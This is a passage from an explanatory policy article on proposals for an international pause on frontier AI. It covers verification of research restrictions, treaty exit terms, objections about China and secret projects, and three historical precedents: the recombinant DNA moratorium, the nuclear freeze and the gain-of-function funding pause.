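Research is much harder to monitor than large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed around half of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a big data centre. If inspectors reviewed all training at declared sites for unfamiliar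 methods, the team could not use its discoveries there without exposing itself.

Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research or prevent breaches. Some already exist in other fields. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though no state has ever used this right. Other methods, such as proving what a chip is computing without revealing company secrets, still need years of development or may never be robust.

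Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects. Both depend on people knowing about the project. If AI systems take over the research, a secret data centre will need far fewer people. This is why Scher thinks such sites are the hardest problem, and why an agreement made before that point would be easier to check.

Governments would also need a way to decide together which uses of computing power to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A explains how states would see and destroy each other's computing power but says almost nothing about how they would approve or forbid a particular use. A member of the Plan A team replied that research transparency and a credible threat would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. That may be true, but a pause that requires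 the United States and China to keep agreeing would be fragile without rules for settling disagreements.

### How an agreement would end

A state is more likely to sign a treaty if it knows how it can leave, but an easy exit weakens the commitment. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined treaties on the environment and on nuclear, naval and biological weapons. None set out a test for deciding that the danger had passed and the treaty could end. They mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

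Finke considers several such tests for AI. A fixed end date is clear but unrelated to whether AI has become safe, and as it approached, companies would prepare to resume development at full speed. An expert panel could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might resent losing the decision. An absence of accidents is easy to observe, but it would be little evidence that stronger models, which nobody had been allowed to build, would be safe. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an accident deliberately.

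Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large AI data centre, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

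This plan avoids having to define safe superintelligence now, but if an extension needs everyone's consent, a government that wants the pause to end can end it by refusing to agree to anything. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could decide, which would prevent this but might discourage the states left out from joining.

Notice periods have not prevented disputes over past treaty withdrawals. North Korea announced its departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and some states still do not accept that it legally left. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after giving notice, because it wanted defences that the treaty forbade.

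### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that a pause would give China the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Gan's model partly supports this. In his example, the United States could pause for up to 12 months and keep its lead, but some domestic rules that slow development late in the process both let the follower catch up and raise the worldwide risk of catastrophe. Supporters of a pause reply that they want both countries to stop. Kokotajlo adds that much of China's progress builds on American work, so slowing American development would also slow China's.

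That reply only partly settles the matter for Plan A. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that the US has 80% of the world's computing power before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 the shares would be 35% and 20%, and China would have access to all published algorithms. If the deal then failed, China would be in a much better position than today. Forethought still thinks the plan reduces the danger from AI by more than it increases the chance of Chinese dominance.

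A secret project could also overtake countries that keep the agreement. The plan's contributor accepts that a government might hide 1.5% of its computing power, but says the AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about that estimate and says its members had different intuitions. The estimate also depends on keeping new algorithms from the secret project, which is difficult if legitimate researchers must publish theirs.

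Delay would mean lost lives as well as lost profit if AI would otherwise cure diseases sooner. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, arguing that people can enjoy the benefits only if they avoid the risks. He expects even today's AI to transform society over the next 20 years as much as the internet did. The plan's contributor accepts that waiting also leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that advanced AI might have prevented. How long a pause should last therefore depends on how quickly it reduces the danger. In Gan's calibration, a one-year mutual pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a two-year pause cuts it to 7%. But these figures assume that the danger ends once one country succeeds. If the other country's programme remains dangerous, the two-year pause leaves a 79% risk.

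A pause could also concentrate power. Scher warns that governments could use monitoring of researchers for political repression, and Finke notes that a single international AI project could become powerful compared with the states that created it. Kokotajlo replies that an unrestrained race is worse, because it could leave a few executives or one president in control of a huge population of AI systems. Plan A would make companies publish their research so that others could catch up. Publishing would do more to limit companies' power than governments', because governments would control the chips.

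Forethought objects that a pause could make the eventual race faster. Under Plan A, total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2040, a process that might have taken a year could therefore take less than a day.

Plan A proposes ensuring that this computing power would not survive a breakdown of the agreement. American data centres would be built in places such as Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones in places such as Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the other side kept sending permission. Forethought doubts that leaders would carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed its data centres, it would expect to lose its own, along with most of an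 economy that by then depended on them, so it might prefer to race. The same fear of retaliation encourages restraint in nuclear deterrence, but here it would discourage the punishment needed to enforce the agreement.

Forethought tentatively prefers to halt hardware production first and let software improve slowly. This would also stop the clock in Gan's model, because growth in computing power drives that clock. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and Forethought thinks AI may be harder to make safe when it improves through better software than when it improves through more computing power.

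### Three earlier pauses

Scientists, campaigners and governments have tried to stop dangerous work before. The three cases below differ in who had to agree and how easily anyone could cheat.

| | Recombinant DNA moratorium | US nuclear freeze movement | Gain-of-function funding pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Eleven scientists led by Paul Berg, in July 1974 | The researcher Randall Forsberg and a mass movement, from 1980 | Scientists worried about laboratory accidents, in 2014 |
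| Who agreed | Researchers around the world | Voters in nine of ten states and the House of Representatives, but not the Senate or President Reagan | The US government |
| Whether it bound | No; it was voluntary | No; no freeze took effect | Yes, for new federal funding |
| How long it lasted | About seven months | The campaign peaked in 1982–83 | Just over three years |
| What it changed | Safety rules replaced the moratorium | Pressure for arms control, though its effect is disputed | Case-by-case review of the riskiest projects |

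In 1974, soon after biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a group convened by the National Academy of Sciences and led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. The group feared that altered bacteria might spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. Berg later recalled that researchers universally complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded in 1976, and later relaxed them as the feared disasters failed to occur.

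The repeated-game condition helps explain why this moratorium held. A biologist gained little from a few months' head start and could claim credit only by publishing, which would have revealed the breach. The warning also came from the people doing the work, as many AI warnings do. But AI developers can profit from a secret advance without publishing anything, and they have investors to satisfy. Such pressure can lead biologists to break rules too, as in 1977, when a California team racing to clone the insulin gene used genetic material that the new rules had not yet cleared.

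The nuclear freeze is closer to what AI campaigners want, and the group Irreplaceable has modelled its campaign on it. Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had stopped. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and the House passed a non-binding resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149. Reagan argued that a freeze would reward the Soviet Union for its military build-up. The Senate rejected the resolution, and Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against an opponent who supported a freeze.

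Public support therefore failed to produce a pause because a president opposed it, and AI campaigners are in the same position now. The movement may still have contributed to the 1987 treaty in which Reagan agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protesters much of the credit, while others point to Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power or Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. The case provides little evidence about cheating, because there was never a freeze agreement to break. It does show that a government may refuse to join if it thinks a pause would lock in its rival's advantage. A freeze on missiles would have been easier to check than one on AI, since satellites could count silos. A frozen arsenal also would not have had AI's problem of growing computing power, because missiles don't make it quicker to build better missiles.

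Gain-of-function research can make a virus more dangerous to study how it might evolve. In 2014, government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Hundreds of scientists called for limits on the riskiest experiments. That October, the White House stopped new funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked researchers to pause existing projects voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted 10 of them. It ended in December 2017, when officials introduced a review process for such studies. In May 2025, Trump ordered new restrictions.

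Accidents led to the pause on virus experiments after years of warnings had failed to, as with OpenAI's pauses in 2026. Officials also had to decide which projects were dangerous and which helped to protect people, much as Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research. The government could stop the experiments it funded by withholding its money, but the pause did not apply to privately funded or foreign laboratories. The government has no such control over AI companies, which raise their funds from investors and customers.

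The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, unlike the three cases, tested whether rival states would keep an agreement that one of them could break in secret. It banned a class of weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it while expanding a secret weapons programme. The programme ran for about two decades before Boris Yeltsin, as Finke notes, admitted the violation.
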